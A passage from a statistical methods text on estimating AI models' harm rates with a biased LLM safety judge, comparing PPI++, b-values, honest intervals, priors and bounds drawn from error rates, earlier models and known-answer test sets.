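| Method | Chance of passing at a true rate of 3% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | About 70% | About 5% |
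| PPI++ | About 90% | About 5% |
| Feng and colleagues' test | About 45% | About 5% |
| Precision-weighted, bias limit 1.09 points | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Precision-weighted, bias limit 2.18 points | Over 99% | Under 1% |

The last two rows show how assuming a bound on the judge's bias can help or mislead. The bias is −0.7 points at a true rate of 3% and −1.5 points at 5%. An assumed bound of 2.18 points covers both biases, and the method then separates the two models almost perfectly, which PPI++ cannot do with 400 labels. A bound of 1.09 points covers only the first, and the method passes both models. An evaluator with sound outside evidence that the judge under-reports by no more than about 2 points would gain a lot from the method.

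Without such evidence, the choice depends on the same considerations as the choice between PPI++ and Rogan-Gladen. PPI++ is better with fresh labels from the model under test, and Feng and colleagues' test is better when only the harm rate has changed since people labelled the answers. The safer model has a true harm rate of 1%, and the judge flags 1.1% of its answers. This is well below the pass mark of 2.4% for a 5% limit, and the model would pass at any limit down to about 2.3%. PPI++ and the precision-weighted bound are unreliable here because both treat the old human labels as if they came from a sample of the new model's answers.

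The b-value requires the least information, only the two estimates and their standard errors, so a reader can calculate it from a published report that gives human and judge results for separate samples. Feng and colleagues' test and PPI++ both need answers that both people and the judge have labelled.

### What a report should show

Zou and Ding recommend that researchers who combine studies report the ordinary results, a sequence of intervals, the largest bias at which the finding remains significant, and the smallest bias compatible with the data. The equivalent for a judge is a plot of the upper bound against the assumed bias that also shows the release limit. Next to the plot, the evaluator should report the b-value, the judge's estimated bias with its interval, and the results that need no bound.

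For the running example, the evaluator could report that the model passes a 5% limit only if the judge under-reports harm by less than 1.35 percentage points (b = 1.24, with 400 human labels). On the shared answers, the judge under-reported harm by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from about zero to 3.0 points. Without a bias bound, the upper bound on the harm rate is 6.3% with PPI++ and 6.8% with human labels alone, so the model does not pass. Most readers would conclude that the evaluator needs more human labels.

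The b-value should be reported in both units for the same reason as the bias bound. With 1,600 human labels and the same 5.0% harmful, it would double to about 2.5 standard errors but remain at 1.35 points. Zou and Ding reanalysed trials of antidepressants and of psychedelic-assisted therapy, and their version of the b-value was 20.5 for antidepressants and 5.7 for psychedelic-assisted therapy. These figures make the antidepressant result look almost four times as robust. In points on the depression scale that the trials used, they are about 12.8 and 10.2, a much smaller difference.

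The overall bias can also hide large errors on particular kinds of answer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends reporting bias separately for subsets of the data, even for accurate judges. In its tests of judges comparing two answers, the weakest judge changed 32% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, and the strongest changed 12–15%.

The evaluator should fix the limit and the main method, as well as the bias bound, before seeing the results. Someone who runs two valid tests and reports whichever passes can have a false-pass rate of up to 10% instead of 5%. The same problem arises with the choice of judge. Feng and colleagues advise choosing the judge on separate labelled data or correcting for multiple tests.

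### A large b-value does not mean a small bias

The b-value measures how much bias a conclusion can withstand. It doesn't measure the judge's actual bias, but a reader who sees that a pass "holds for biases of up to 4 standard errors" may well feel reassured about the judge.

The broken judge shows how misleading this can be. It flags only 0.5% of answers when reviewers find 5.0% harmful, yet its precision-weighted b-value at a 5% limit is 4.1, compared with 1.24 for the original judge. The b-value is higher because missing more harm lowers the flag rate and so increases its distance from the limit. In percentage points, the b-value is 4.44 and the estimated shortfall is 4.5, so the data do not support the pass, but readers can see this only if the report gives both numbers. Soft-thresholding reduces the problem but does not remove it. Its b-value still rises from 1.25 to 1.9, or 2.1 percentage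 points, which is less than half the estimated shortfall.

Zou and Ding point out that the smallest bias compatible with the data is a lower limit, whereas a valid interval requires an upper limit on the bias. In the running example, a bias of zero is just compatible with the shared answers, but this does not justify a pass because the actual bias could be larger. Zou and Ding therefore tell researchers to compare the b-value with outside knowledge, such as the biases of earlier, related studies.

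The title *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) can also mislead, because the paper's guarantee covers only the kinds of judge bias that the evaluator has measured, such as sensitivity to formatting. Its authors caution that readers can misinterpret the guarantee if the measurements miss a larger source of bias, and they make no claim about the judge's absolute accuracy. A judge could meet the guarantee and still under-report harm by more than 1.35 points.

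## Why the same data cannot supply the bound

To interpret a b-value, the evaluator still has to decide how much judge bias is plausible. If the evaluator estimates the bias from the labels already collected and uses the upper confidence limit on its size as the bound, the bound is always too loose to help, even though this method seems more objective than a personal judgment.

In the running example, the judge's figure is 1.5 points below the reviewers'. The standard error of this difference, σ, is 1.09 points, so the 95% interval for the judge bias runs from −3.6 to +0.6 points. A bound taken from this interval would be 3.6 points. The harm-rate figures below are again new calculations.

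### The confidence limit as a bound

Write g for the observed difference, τ̂₁ − τ̂₀. The bound taken from the data is

B = |g| + 1.96σ.

Even if the judge and the reviewers agreed exactly, B would be 1.96σ, or 2.14 points. The precision-weighted interval is shorter than the human-only interval only for bounds below 2.0 points, so no result could give a useful bound.

In fact, the new interval always contains the whole human-only interval. Suppose the judge's figure is the lower of the two, and write w for the judge's weight, γ/(1 + γ). The precision-weighted estimate is τ̂₀ − w|g|, and the honest interval extends at least wB + 1.645σ₀/√(1 + γ) on each side of it. When these are added, the terms in |g| cancel, so the upper end is at least

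τ̂₀ + σ₀ × [1.96 × √(γ/(1 + γ)) + 1.645/√(1 + γ)].

The bracket is greater than 1.96 whenever the judge's estimate is at least as precise as the human one, so the upper end is above that of the human-only interval. The lower end is 2w|g| further from τ̂₀ than the upper end is. If the judge's estimate is higher than the human one, the same argument applies with the ends reversed. In the example, the interval runs from zero to 7.3%, compared with 2.9% to 7.1% for the human labels alone.

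More judge labels only bring the bracket closer to 1.96. More human labels tighten the bound, but they shorten the human-only interval at the same rate.

The 400 answers labelled by both people and the judge give a more precise estimate of the bias, with an interval from −3.0 to 0.0 points. If the ten disagreements had been five misses and five false alarms, the bound from these labels would have been about 1.5 points. That would improve on the human-only interval, but improving on PPI++ requires a bound below 1.4 points. A symmetric bound has to allow for the estimated bias in both directions, whereas PPI subtracts it.

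If an evaluator used the estimated bias of 1.5 points as the bound, the interval would be 1.9% to 5.2%, but it would not have 95% coverage. When the judge's harm rate is lower than the reviewers', this method always puts the upper end only 0.15 points above the human-only estimate. The interval therefore misses the true rate whenever that estimate is more than 0.15 points too low, which happens almost half the time. If the judge's true bias were −1.5 points, coverage would be about 56%.

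### What the labels can rule out

The labels can show that a bound is too small. For the broken judge, which flags only 0.5% of answers, the interval for the bias runs from about −6.6 to −2.4 points. This rules out every bound below 2.4 points, including any that would make the combined interval shorter than the human one. For the original judge, the interval from separate samples includes zero, so it rules out no bound.

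The data can therefore show that a judge is too biased to be useful, but not that its bias is small enough. *Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2018) describes the same limitation in tests of economic models whose assumptions hold only approximately.

### Intervals that try to shorten themselves

A more sophisticated method might use the data to set the interval's length, making it shorter when the judge and the reviewers agree. The simplest version uses the pretest rule to choose between the short precision-weighted interval and the human-only one. In the newspaper example, Armstrong and colleagues found that this kind of interval's coverage can fall to 67%. With a very precise judge that under-reports harm by half a point, coverage is about 4%, because the test usually fails to detect the bias and the short interval then misses the true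 rate.

Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, showed that the difficulty is not specific to one method. He considered estimating the height of an unknown curve at one point when the analyst does not know how smooth the curve is. Smoother curves are easier to estimate, so the analyst would like a shorter interval when the curve is smooth. Low proved that this is impossible if the interval must also keep its coverage for rougher curves. For any smooth curve, a rougher one with a different height at that point would produce almost the same data, and the interval usually has to include both heights.

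*An adaptation theory for nonparametric confidence intervals* (Cai and Low, 2004) reduces the argument to a choice between two values, and this reduction applies directly to the judge. Suppose the judge has labelled enough answers for the evaluator to know that its expected flag rate is 3.5%. The true harm rate could be 3.5%, if the judge is unbiased, or 5.0%, if it under-reports by 1.5 percentage points. The judge's labels look the same in both cases, so only the human sample can distinguish them.

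An honest interval may leave out 5.0% at most 5% of the time when 5.0% is the true rate. When 3.5% is the true rate, even the best test on the human sample can then rule out 5.0% only 39% of the time. The interval may also leave out 3.5% itself at most 5% of the time, so it contains both values at least 56% of the time. Its average length is therefore at least 0.56 × 1.5, or 0.83 points, although the judge is unbiased and its own interval would have almost no length. For two harm rates a distance d apart, the same steps give

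average length ≥ d × [0.95 − Φ(d/σ₀ − 1.645)].

A pair like this exists for every distance d, and considering them all at once gives a much stronger result. The average length of an interval equals the probability that it includes each possible harm rate, added up over all rates. When the truth is a distance d away, an honest interval includes a given rate with probability at least 1 − Φ(d/σ₀ − 1.645). Adding this up over distances in both directions gives

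average length ≥ 2σ₀ × [0.95 × 1.645 + φ(1.645)] = 3.33σ₀,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The human-only interval is 3.92σ₀ long, so no honest interval can be more than 15% shorter on average, even if the judge is perfect. Armstrong and Kolesár derive the same 85% ratio for the general case in which some of the evidence is valid and the error in the rest has no limit.

Even the 15% reduction would come from guessing the true harm rate in advance and designing the interval around that guess, not from the judge. If the guess were wrong, the interval would be longer. One-sided bounds allow no such reduction. With only the two separate estimates and no limit on the judge's bias, the evaluator cannot improve on the human-only upper bound of 6.8%. With paired labels, the same argument applies to the PPI++ upper bound of 6.3%.

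Starting from a loose bound does not help much either. An evaluator might assume that the bias is at most 5 points and hope for a shorter interval if the actual bias is close to zero. Armstrong and Kolesár prove that such an interval is, on average, at least 72% as long as the best fixed-length interval for the loose bound. Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, found the same obstacle when combining medical trials with patient records. Apart from constant factors, the shortest possible length depends on the largest bias the analyst allows for, not on the actual bias.

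Unlike an interval, a point estimate can work well without an assumed bound. Chen, Zhang and Ye prove that a soft-thresholding estimate comes within logarithmic factors of the accuracy of an analyst who knows the best bound. If the judge is nearly unbiased, the estimate is usually close to the truth, but the evaluator can't tell whether the judge is nearly unbiased. To construct an interval, the evaluator has to know how large the error might be, which depends on the unknown bias. As Low observed, an estimate may adapt even though no one can tell from the data how accurate it is. The review *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012) notes that the common practice of centring an interval on an adaptive estimate generally makes the interval longer than necessary.

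### Differences an honest test cannot detect

Freeman (2026), in *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*, studied how much honesty reduces a test's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real difference. If the bias may be as large as B in either direction, an honest test cannot reliably detect a difference smaller than 2B. Freeman calls this range the "dead zone".

If the judge's bias is at most one percentage point and the release limit is a 5% harm rate, two different models can have the same flag rate of 4%. One has a true harm rate of 3% and a judge that over-reports by one point, and the other has a true rate of 5% and a judge that under-reports by one point. A valid test may pass the 5% model at most 5% of the time. Because the judge's labels cannot distinguish the two models, the test also passes the 3% model at most 5% of the time when the judge over-reports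 by one point.

The factor of two arises because the bias could have either sign. One point of possible under-reporting forces the evaluator to set a stricter pass mark, and one point of over-reporting makes a safe model look worse. More judge labels do not help inside the dead zone, and just outside it the evaluator needs a great many. Compared with a test that can assume an unbiased judge, Freeman's formula for the number of labels needed gives a ratio of

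(d / (d − 2B))²,

where d is the distance from the limit. With a one-point bound, a model 3 points below the limit requires 9 times as many judge labels, and one 2.5 points below requires 25 times as many. At 2 points, no number is enough.

Freeman's main examples have no separate unbiased estimate, but the evaluator has one from 400 human labels. The table shows the evaluator's guaranteed chance of passing a safe model when the judge's bias is at most one point. For simplicity, the standard error of the human estimate is fixed at 1.09 points, although it would be smaller for a safer model.

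| Distance below the limit (points) | Judge labels only | Human labels only | Best test using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% | 23% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 2.0 | 5% | 58% | 58% |
| 2.1 | 29% | 61% | 72% |
| 2.3 | 95% | 68% | 99% |

Inside the dead zone, the judge adds nothing to the guarantee, because some allowed bias would make its labels uninformative. Beyond two points, its precision quickly becomes valuable. The actual chance of passing can be much higher than the guaranteed one. In the earlier comparison of methods, the safe model passed over 99% of the time because the judge happened to under-report harm, which made passing easier.

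Freeman recommends reporting 2B next to any honest interval. One of his applications is a study of whether French firms kept a tax cut as profit. The estimate compares firms affected by the cut with others, and it is biased if the two groups' profits would have diverged without the cut. The honest interval excludes zero until the assumed divergence reaches about 1.75 times the largest divergence seen before the reform. But an effect as large as the estimate is inside the dead zone once the assumed divergence reaches about 1.23 times that largest divergence.

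In the harm example, the model passes the 5% limit under a one-point bound, although the combined estimate of 3.5% is only 1.5 points below the limit. The pass is valid if the bound is correct. But the evaluator could not have been confident of a pass beforehand, because an equally safe model would probably have failed if the judge had over-reported harm by a point.

### Bounds from outside the sample

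These results still allow an evaluator to use a bound from other evidence, such as past validation of the judge, but the evaluator has to fix the bound before seeing the evaluation results. *Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap* (Shirota, 2026) sets the same condition for a method that combines data from two populations.

The guarantee then depends on a bound that we can only partly check with the labels. The bound must also be small enough to improve on PPI++. If the judge's bias is −1.5 points, any correct symmetric bound is at least 1.5 points, so even knowing the exact size of the bias would not give a small enough bound.

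Knowing the direction of the bias can be more useful. If the judge never over-reports harm, the true harm rate is at least the judge's expected flag rate. The evaluator can then say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is above 3.3%, without assuming a limit on how much harm the judge misses. Armstrong and Kolesár point out that knowing the direction of the bias may improve a one-sided bound on only one side. Here it improves the lower bound, which can show that a model is unsafe. A release decision depends on the upper bound, and to improve that, the evaluator would have to know that the judge never under-reports harm, which is much harder to defend.

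### A prior distribution for the bias

Instead of a hard limit, the evaluator can describe the judge's bias with a *prior distribution*, which gives a probability to each possible value before the data arrive. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation s of 1 point. The judge's figure then has two sources of error, its bias and its sampling error, so its variance as an estimate of the harm rate is s² + σ₁². If the evaluator has no prior view of the harm rate itself, the combined estimate is again a precision-weighted average, with

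judge's weight = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁² + s²).

In the example, the judge gets 54% of the weight, the estimate is 4.2%, and the 95% interval runs from 2.7% to 5.6%. Starting from PPI++ instead of the human-only estimate gives an interval of about 3.2% to 5.6%, narrower than the PPI++ interval of 3.5% to 6.5%.

The evaluator gives up a coverage guarantee for each particular bias. The interval based on the human-only estimate has 95% coverage on average over the prior. Its coverage is over 99% if the judge is unbiased, about 90% if the bias is 1.5 points in either direction, and about 36% if it is 3 points. Shirota likewise warns that an uncalibrated Bayesian interval does not keep the honest guarantee.

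The result also depends on s, which the evaluator must choose. The interval is 2.9% to 4.7% with s = 0.5 and 2.8% to 6.5% with s = 2. The labels cannot determine s, because a single observed difference of 1.5 points, with a standard error of 1.09, is compatible with all three values of s. A developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about the prior and therefore about the result. Armstrong and colleagues suggest adaptive point estimates as a compromise between people with different beliefs, but only if everyone loses little accuracy by accepting them. That argument does not work well here because the judge is so much more precise than the human sample that the loss is too large.

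### Average guarantees

An evaluator can also keep the usual idea of coverage but accept less than 95% for some possible biases. Armstrong and colleagues consider this reasonable for researchers who accept, for example, coverage between 90% and 97% in return for a shorter interval. In the newspaper example, they shorten the human-only margin from 1.96 to 1.62 standard errors and put it around the soft-thresholding estimate. Coverage is then 95% if there is no bias and 87% in the worst case.

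The trade-off is less attractive in the harm example. With a soft threshold of 0.71, the interval is 4.2% ± about 1.4 percentage points. Its coverage is 95% if the judge is unbiased but falls to about 68% if the judge is badly biased. The PPI++ interval is only slightly longer and has about 95% coverage whatever the bias.

An organisation that runs many evaluations could aim for 95% coverage across all of them. Suppose it has good evidence that the judge's bias stays within one point in 96 of every 100 evaluations. It could then use 99% honest intervals with a one-point bound, and at least 95% of them would contain the true rate (0.96 × 0.99 = 0.9504). In the example, moving from a 95% to a 99% interval under the same bound widens it only slightly, from 1.14 to 1.21 points on either side.

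The drawback is that most of the errors occur in the evaluations where the bound fails. The interval could miss the true harm rate in every one of those evaluations without bringing average coverage below 95%. If they are mainly evaluations of models whose harmful answers the judge fails to detect, the organisation would report reliable harm rates for most models but rates far too low for some of the most dangerous ones.

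## Deriving a bound from error rates and past validation

An evaluator who assumes a bound on the judge's bias needs evidence for it from outside the sample being evaluated. That evidence could be information about the judge's error rates, its record on earlier models, or its results on answers with known correct labels. The harm-rate figures below are again new calculations.

### How error rates determine the bias

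Recall that the judge's bias is

Δ = FPR × (1 − τ) − FNR × τ.

The table applies this to the judge in the running example, which flags 0.5% of safe answers and misses 40% of harmful ones.

| True harm rate | Added by false alarms (points) | Removed by missed harm (points) | Judge bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.53 | 0.08 | +0.45 |
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.40 | +0.12 |
| 3% | 0.51 | 1.20 | −0.69 |
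| 5% | 0.50 | 2.00 | −1.50 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 4.00 | −3.53 |

When harm is rare, the bias is close to the false positive rate, because there are few harmful answers to miss. At a true harm rate of 5%, for example, one extra point of false positives raises the bias by 0.95 points, while one extra point of false negatives lowers it by only 0.05. To know the bias to within half a point, an evaluator would need to know the false positive rate to within about half a point, but the false negative rate only to within 10 points.

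The bias varies from row to row even though the judge stays the same, so a bound on the bias holds only for some range of harm rates. But the harm rate is what the evaluator is trying to find. The evaluator can avoid this circularity by assuming limits on the judge's error rates instead and working out which harm rates are consistent with its flag rate.

### A reasonable range that is too wide

Suppose the evaluator is confident that the judge misses between 20% and 60% of harmful answers and flags between 0% and 1% of safe ones. For any pair of error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the harm rate that would produce the observed flag rate of 3.5%:

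τ = (0.035 − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

The harm rate is lowest when the judge raises many false alarms and misses little harm, which gives 0.025/0.79, or about 3.2%. It is highest when the judge raises no false alarms and misses 60% of harm, which gives 0.035/0.40, or 8.75%. Every rate in between is also possible, and this range does not yet account for chance variation in the flag rate.

The judge's bias could then be anywhere from −5.25 to +0.3 points. A symmetric bound would have to be 5.25 points, or 4.8 human standard errors, and only a bound below 2.0 points improves on the human labels alone. Using the range directly is better, but its half-width is still 2.8 points, compared with 2.1 for the human-only interval and 1.5 for PPI++.

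These limits are not especially cautious. The judge missed 8 of 20 harmful answers, which gives a 95% interval of about 22% to 61% for the false negative rate, almost the same as the assumed range. It wrongly flagged 2 of 380 safe answers, which gives an interval of 0.1% to 1.9% for the false positive rate, so the labels don't rule out a rate above the assumed limit of 1%.

Most of the bound's width comes from uncertainty about the false negative rate. Fixing the false positive rate at 0.5% leaves possible harm rates from 3.8% to 7.6%, while fixing the false negative rate at 40% narrows the range to between 4.2% and 5.8%.

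A release decision requires only an upper bound on the harm rate, and for that one assumption is enough. The judge flags at least the harmful answers it catches, so

τ ≤ flag rate / (1 − largest plausible FNR).

After allowing for chance in the flag rate, the model in the example passes a 5% limit on the harm rate if the judge misses no more than 27% of harmful answers. That assumption is hard to defend when the judge missed 40% of the 20 harmful answers that reviewers found. A weaker assumption can be enough for a much safer model. If the true harm rate is 1%, the judge flags about 1.1% of answers. Assuming that the judge misses no more than 60% of harmful answers then gives an upper bound of 3.0%, which is within the 5% limit.

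### Constrained maximum likelihood

Shen and colleagues build limits on the error rates into the estimate itself. Maximum likelihood finds the harm rate and error rates under which the observed labels would be most probable. In the running example, the quantity to maximise is

12 log[τ(1 − FNR)] + 8 log[τ × FNR] + 2 log[(1 − τ)FPR] + 378 log[(1 − τ)(1 − FPR)] + 1,400 log f + 38,600 log(1 − f),

where f = FPR + (1 − FNR − FPR)τ is the expected flag rate. The first four terms come from the 400 answers that both people and the judge labelled, and the last two from the judge's 40,000. The constrained version considers only error rates within set ranges.

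Shen and colleagues calculate these ranges from the human-labelled answers. They start by treating all error rates as equally likely, update on the labels, and take the middle 75% of the resulting distribution as a 75% credible interval. In the example, the intervals are about 29% to 53% for the false negative rate and 0.3% to 1.3% for the false positive rate. They don't change the result here, because the unconstrained fit (a 5.0% harm rate, a 40% false negative rate and a 0.5% false positive rate) already lies inside both. The intervals matter when the judge's large sample would otherwise push the fitted error rates outside them.

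In one experiment, Shen and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge to estimate how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers. The constraints reduced mean squared error by about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A stratified version divided the answers into three groups by the judge's confidence and fitted separate rates for each. Its error was up to about 30% lower than the strongest alternative's, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. Because sampling variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to adding roughly 10% more human labels, and a 30% reduction to adding roughly 43% more.

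An estimate with a lower mean squared error can still be slightly biased, and an ordinary interval around it may then miss the true rate too often. The evaluator also cannot treat the credible intervals as firm limits, because the probability that both contain the judge's actual error rates, given the human labels, is only 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. The constraints come from labels that the likelihood already uses, so they add no outside evidence about the judge. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover this reuse.

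The theory covers a simpler case, in which the evaluator fixes both error rates at chosen values. If the values are exactly right, the formulas give a standard error of 0.15 points in the harm example, compared with 0.78 for PPI++. If they are wrong, the estimate is biased, and more labels from people or the judge do not remove the bias. Setting the false positive rate half a point too high would make the estimated harm rate about 0.8 points too low, roughly the effect of a 10-point error in the false negative rate. If only one rate is wrong, fixing both reduces mean squared error only when the error is within about 0.5 points for the false positive rate or about 9 points for the false negative rate.

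Accurate outside knowledge of the error rates would therefore help far more than reusing the same labels, which yields a 9% gain. Shen and colleagues propose, as future work, applying error rates from a task with many human labels to one with few.

### Bounds from the judge's record on earlier models

Economists have a similar problem when they estimate a policy's effect by comparing places that adopted it with places that did not. The comparison is biased if the two groups would have diverged even without the policy. Economists cannot observe that divergence after the policy begins, but before then the policy has no effect, so any divergence is bias.

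Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, assume that the unseen bias after a policy is at most M̄ times the largest bias in the periods before it, where the researcher chooses M̄. Manski and Pepper had set bounds this way in a 2018 study of gun laws, and Rambachan and Roth added confidence intervals that account for sampling error. They suggest M̄ = 1 as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the policy as after it and the disturbances in both are likely to be of similar size.

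The researcher can then report the multiple at which the conclusion fails. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) gives an example in which the later bias would have to be twice the largest earlier bias to overturn the finding of a positive effect.

For a judge, the earlier periods become earlier models on which people have checked its labels:

judge bias on the new model ≤ M̄ × largest judge bias on earlier models,

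with both biases measured by their size, ignoring sign. Suppose the judge's measured biases on three earlier models were −0.4, −0.9 and +0.3 points. With M̄ = 1, the bound is 0.9 points and the new model passes the 5% limit. The b-value in the example is 1.35 points, so the pass holds until the judge's bias reaches 1.5 times its largest earlier value.

This calculation treats the earlier biases as exact. If each was estimated from 400 human labels, with the same rate of disagreement as in the running example, its standard error would be about 0.79 points. The judge's bias on the second model could then have been −2.4 points instead of −0.9. To allow for this, the evaluator can add 1.96 standard errors to the largest measured bias, which gives a bound of 2.4 points with 97.5% confidence. Using a 97.5% upper bound for the new model as well keeps the total chance of error within 5%. The upper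 bound on the harm rate is then 6.1%, slightly lower than the 6.3% from PPI++ but still too high to pass. Passing would require about 5,400 human labels on each earlier model.

Rambachan and Roth use a more refined method, which tests which effects are compatible with both the data and the assumed multiple. They show that a confidence interval with a length fixed in advance would have to be infinitely long under this rule, because the earlier biases could be arbitrarily large.

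### When past bias is a sound guide

The bound is valid only if the causes of the judge's errors are about as strong for the new model as for the earlier ones. The evaluator has to use the same judge with the same instructions, include every earlier model, and measure the earlier biases on random samples with correct human labels. If the evaluator revised the instructions until the judge agreed with people on the earlier models, its record on those models would overstate its performance on a new one.

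The rule can fail even if the judge does not change, because the judge's bias depends on the harm rate. Suppose three earlier models had true harm rates of 1%, 1.3% and 2%. The judge in the example would have had biases of about +0.1, 0 and −0.3 points, so its record would look excellent. On a new model with a 5% harm rate, the same error rates would produce a bias of −1.5 points, about five times the largest earlier value. An evaluator can avoid this problem by applying the multiple to the error rates and then calculating the possible harm rates, but the earlier samples must contain enough harmful answers to measure how many the judge misses.

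An earlier bias may also be small only because the earlier models did not test the judge. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) warns that when the earlier biases are uninformative, the bound shrinks towards zero while the true bias does not. Doubling an earlier bias of 0.1 percentage points gives a bound of only 0.2, so a larger multiple offers little protection. The paper notes that a fixed bound avoids this problem if it is large enough to contain the true bias. For a judge, the evaluator could set a minimum bound in percentage points and use the multiple only when it gives a looser one.

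The bound's reliability also depends on the number of earlier models. If the new model's bias is equally likely to rank anywhere among those of K earlier models, it exceeds the largest of them with probability 1/(K + 1), ignoring measurement error. With three earlier models and M̄ = 1, the bound fails one time in four. Lowering this failure rate to 5% would take 19 earlier models, and the rate would be an average over new models, with no guarantee for any particular one.

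That calculation also assumes the bias has no trend. If biases of −0.3, −0.6 and −0.9 came from successive models, the next might well be −1.2, outside a bound of 0.9. For such cases, Rambachan and Roth offer a different restriction, which extends the trend and limits how much its slope can change. This approach requires precise measurements. With a standard error of 0.79 points for each model, the straight-line forecast of −1.2 has a standard error of about 1.2.

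*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) allows the rule to use an average or weighted average of the earlier biases instead of the largest, so an evaluator could give more weight to models that resemble the new one. The choice affects how robust the result looks. The average size of the three biases in the first example is 0.53 points, so the pass would hold for a bias up to 2.5 times the average, but only 1.5 times the maximum. Both multiples describe the same 1.35 points, which is another reason to report the bound in percentage points.

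*Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) explicitly assumes that if earlier biases are below a threshold, later ones are no larger on average. If the earlier biases are above the threshold, the later bias could be any size. An evaluator could adopt the same rule and set no bound on the bias of a judge that had failed its earlier checks. But passing those checks does not prove that the judge will be as accurate on the next model.

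### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a comparison in which the true effect is known to be zero, so any apparent effect reveals bias. Researchers studying whether flu vaccination prevents hospital admissions for flu can also look at admissions for injuries. The vaccine does not prevent injuries, so if vaccinated people have fewer of these admissions than unvaccinated people, the two groups probably differ in some other way, and that difference may also distort the result for flu.

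*Calibrating confounding strength in sensitivity models for weighting estimators* (Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to choose the limit in this kind of sensitivity analysis. It measures hidden bias as the largest factor by which an unmeasured cause could change the odds that similar patients receive a treatment, so a value of 1 means no hidden bias. Calibrating this value with a negative control means raising it until the range of possible effects on the control outcome includes zero. This gives a lower bound, because the hidden bias must be at least strong enough to explain the false effect. The bound holds only if the control outcome shares its sources of bias with the outcome of interest.

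They tested the method on simulated data in which the true strength was 8. When the hidden cause was moderately correlated with the outcomes, the median lower bound was 4.0. With that value as the limit, the confidence intervals contained the true effect in 55% of 20 simulated datasets, compared with 95% when they used the true strength. With a weak correlation, the median was only 1.5, but the intervals still contained the true effect 95% of the time because the hidden cause added little bias. With a strong correlation, the median was 8.5, so the supposed lower bound was often above the true strength.

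An imperfect control could be wrong in either direction. The median fell to 3.0 when the control outcome lacked one of the hidden causes that affected the main outcome, and rose to 5.0 when the control had an extra hidden cause that did not affect the main outcome.

Baitairian and colleagues also tested a common shortcut, which assumes that hidden causes are about as strong as the measured ones. When the true strength was 5, 8 or 20, one version of the shortcut gave median estimates of 3.8, 3.8 and 3.9, so the estimate barely changed as the hidden bias grew. An evaluator takes a similar shortcut by assuming that a judge's unknown weaknesses are no worse than the ones already measured, such as sensitivity to formatting.

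They also warn against taking a value from another study unless it adjusted for the same measured causes, because the strength of hidden bias depends on what a study has already accounted for. Reusing a judge's published bias requires similar care, since that bias depends on the harm rate of the model the judge was tested on.

### Testing the judge on known answers

For a judge, the closest equivalent of a negative control is a set of answers known to be safe. None of them are harmful, so the share that the judge flags is its false positive rate. The set should include safe answers that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, such as medical advice about overdoses, in about the same proportion as in the model's output. If the set contained only obviously safe answers, such as ones about the weather, the estimated false positive rate would be too low.

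Large sets of safe answers can measure the judge's false positive rate precisely. If the judge flagged 53 of 10,000 representative safe answers, the 95% interval would be about 0.4% to 0.7%. But with the false negative rate still between 20% and 60%, the range of possible harm rates would narrow only from 3.2–8.75% to 3.6–7.9%.

The evaluator also needs harmful answers, which they can write themselves or collect from models without safeguards. Suppose the judge missed 160 of 400 such answers. Using this miss rate and the results on safe answers, the Rogan-Gladen correction would give a 95% interval of 4.4% to 5.6%, much narrower than the 3.5% to 6.5% from PPI++. The narrower interval is justified only if the judge misses the new model's harmful answers at the same rate as these 400.

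Collected harmful answers may well be easier to recognise than real ones. If the judge missed only 10% of the collected answers, the corrected harm rate would be 3.3%, below the true rate of 5%. An evaluator who believes that real harmful answers are at least as hard to recognise can treat the 10% as a lower limit on the false negative rate and conclude that the harm rate is at least 3.3%, apart from sampling error. Like negative controls, the test gives only a lower bound, so it can help show that a model is unsafe but cannot justify releasing it.

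The collected answers can support a pass only if they are at least as hard for the judge to recognise as the model's own. The judge's miss rate on them is then an upper limit on its miss rate for the model's harmful answers, and the model would pass at 5% if that limit were no more than 27%. The reviewers' labels provide a partial check. If the judge missed only 10% of the model's harmful answers, it would miss 8 or more out of 20 about four times in 10,000, so the labels rule out 10%. They do not rule out 27%, because at that rate the judge would miss that many about one time in seven. With only 20 real examples, the evaluator would need other evidence that the test set is hard enough, such as how people chose the answers and whether those answers cover the kinds of harm that the new model produces.

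## How judge bias changes across models, attacks and topics

A bound taken from past validation fails if the judge's bias on the new model exceeds it. In the running example, the bound must be below 2.0 percentage points to improve on 400 human labels, and below 1.4 points to improve on PPI++. Published studies suggest that judge bias often changes by more than these amounts. Most report error rates, so the conversions to harm-rate points below are new calculations that apply the earlier formula for judge bias to their data.

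### Bias in published checks

Papers that rely on a safety judge often check it against a small set of human labels and report how often the two agree, but a high agreement rate can hide a one-sided bias. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 93% of 200 answers. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were harmful answers that the judge called safe, so its estimate of the share of harmful answers was 6 percentage points too low.

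*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes its human and judge labels as closely consistent, but the judge flagged 150 of 300 answers and people flagged 136. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) audited 185 answers to harmful requests and found six false alarms and one miss. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) lists all 233 false alarms and 76 misses from a grader's 5,000 decisions, each about one answer and one category of harm.

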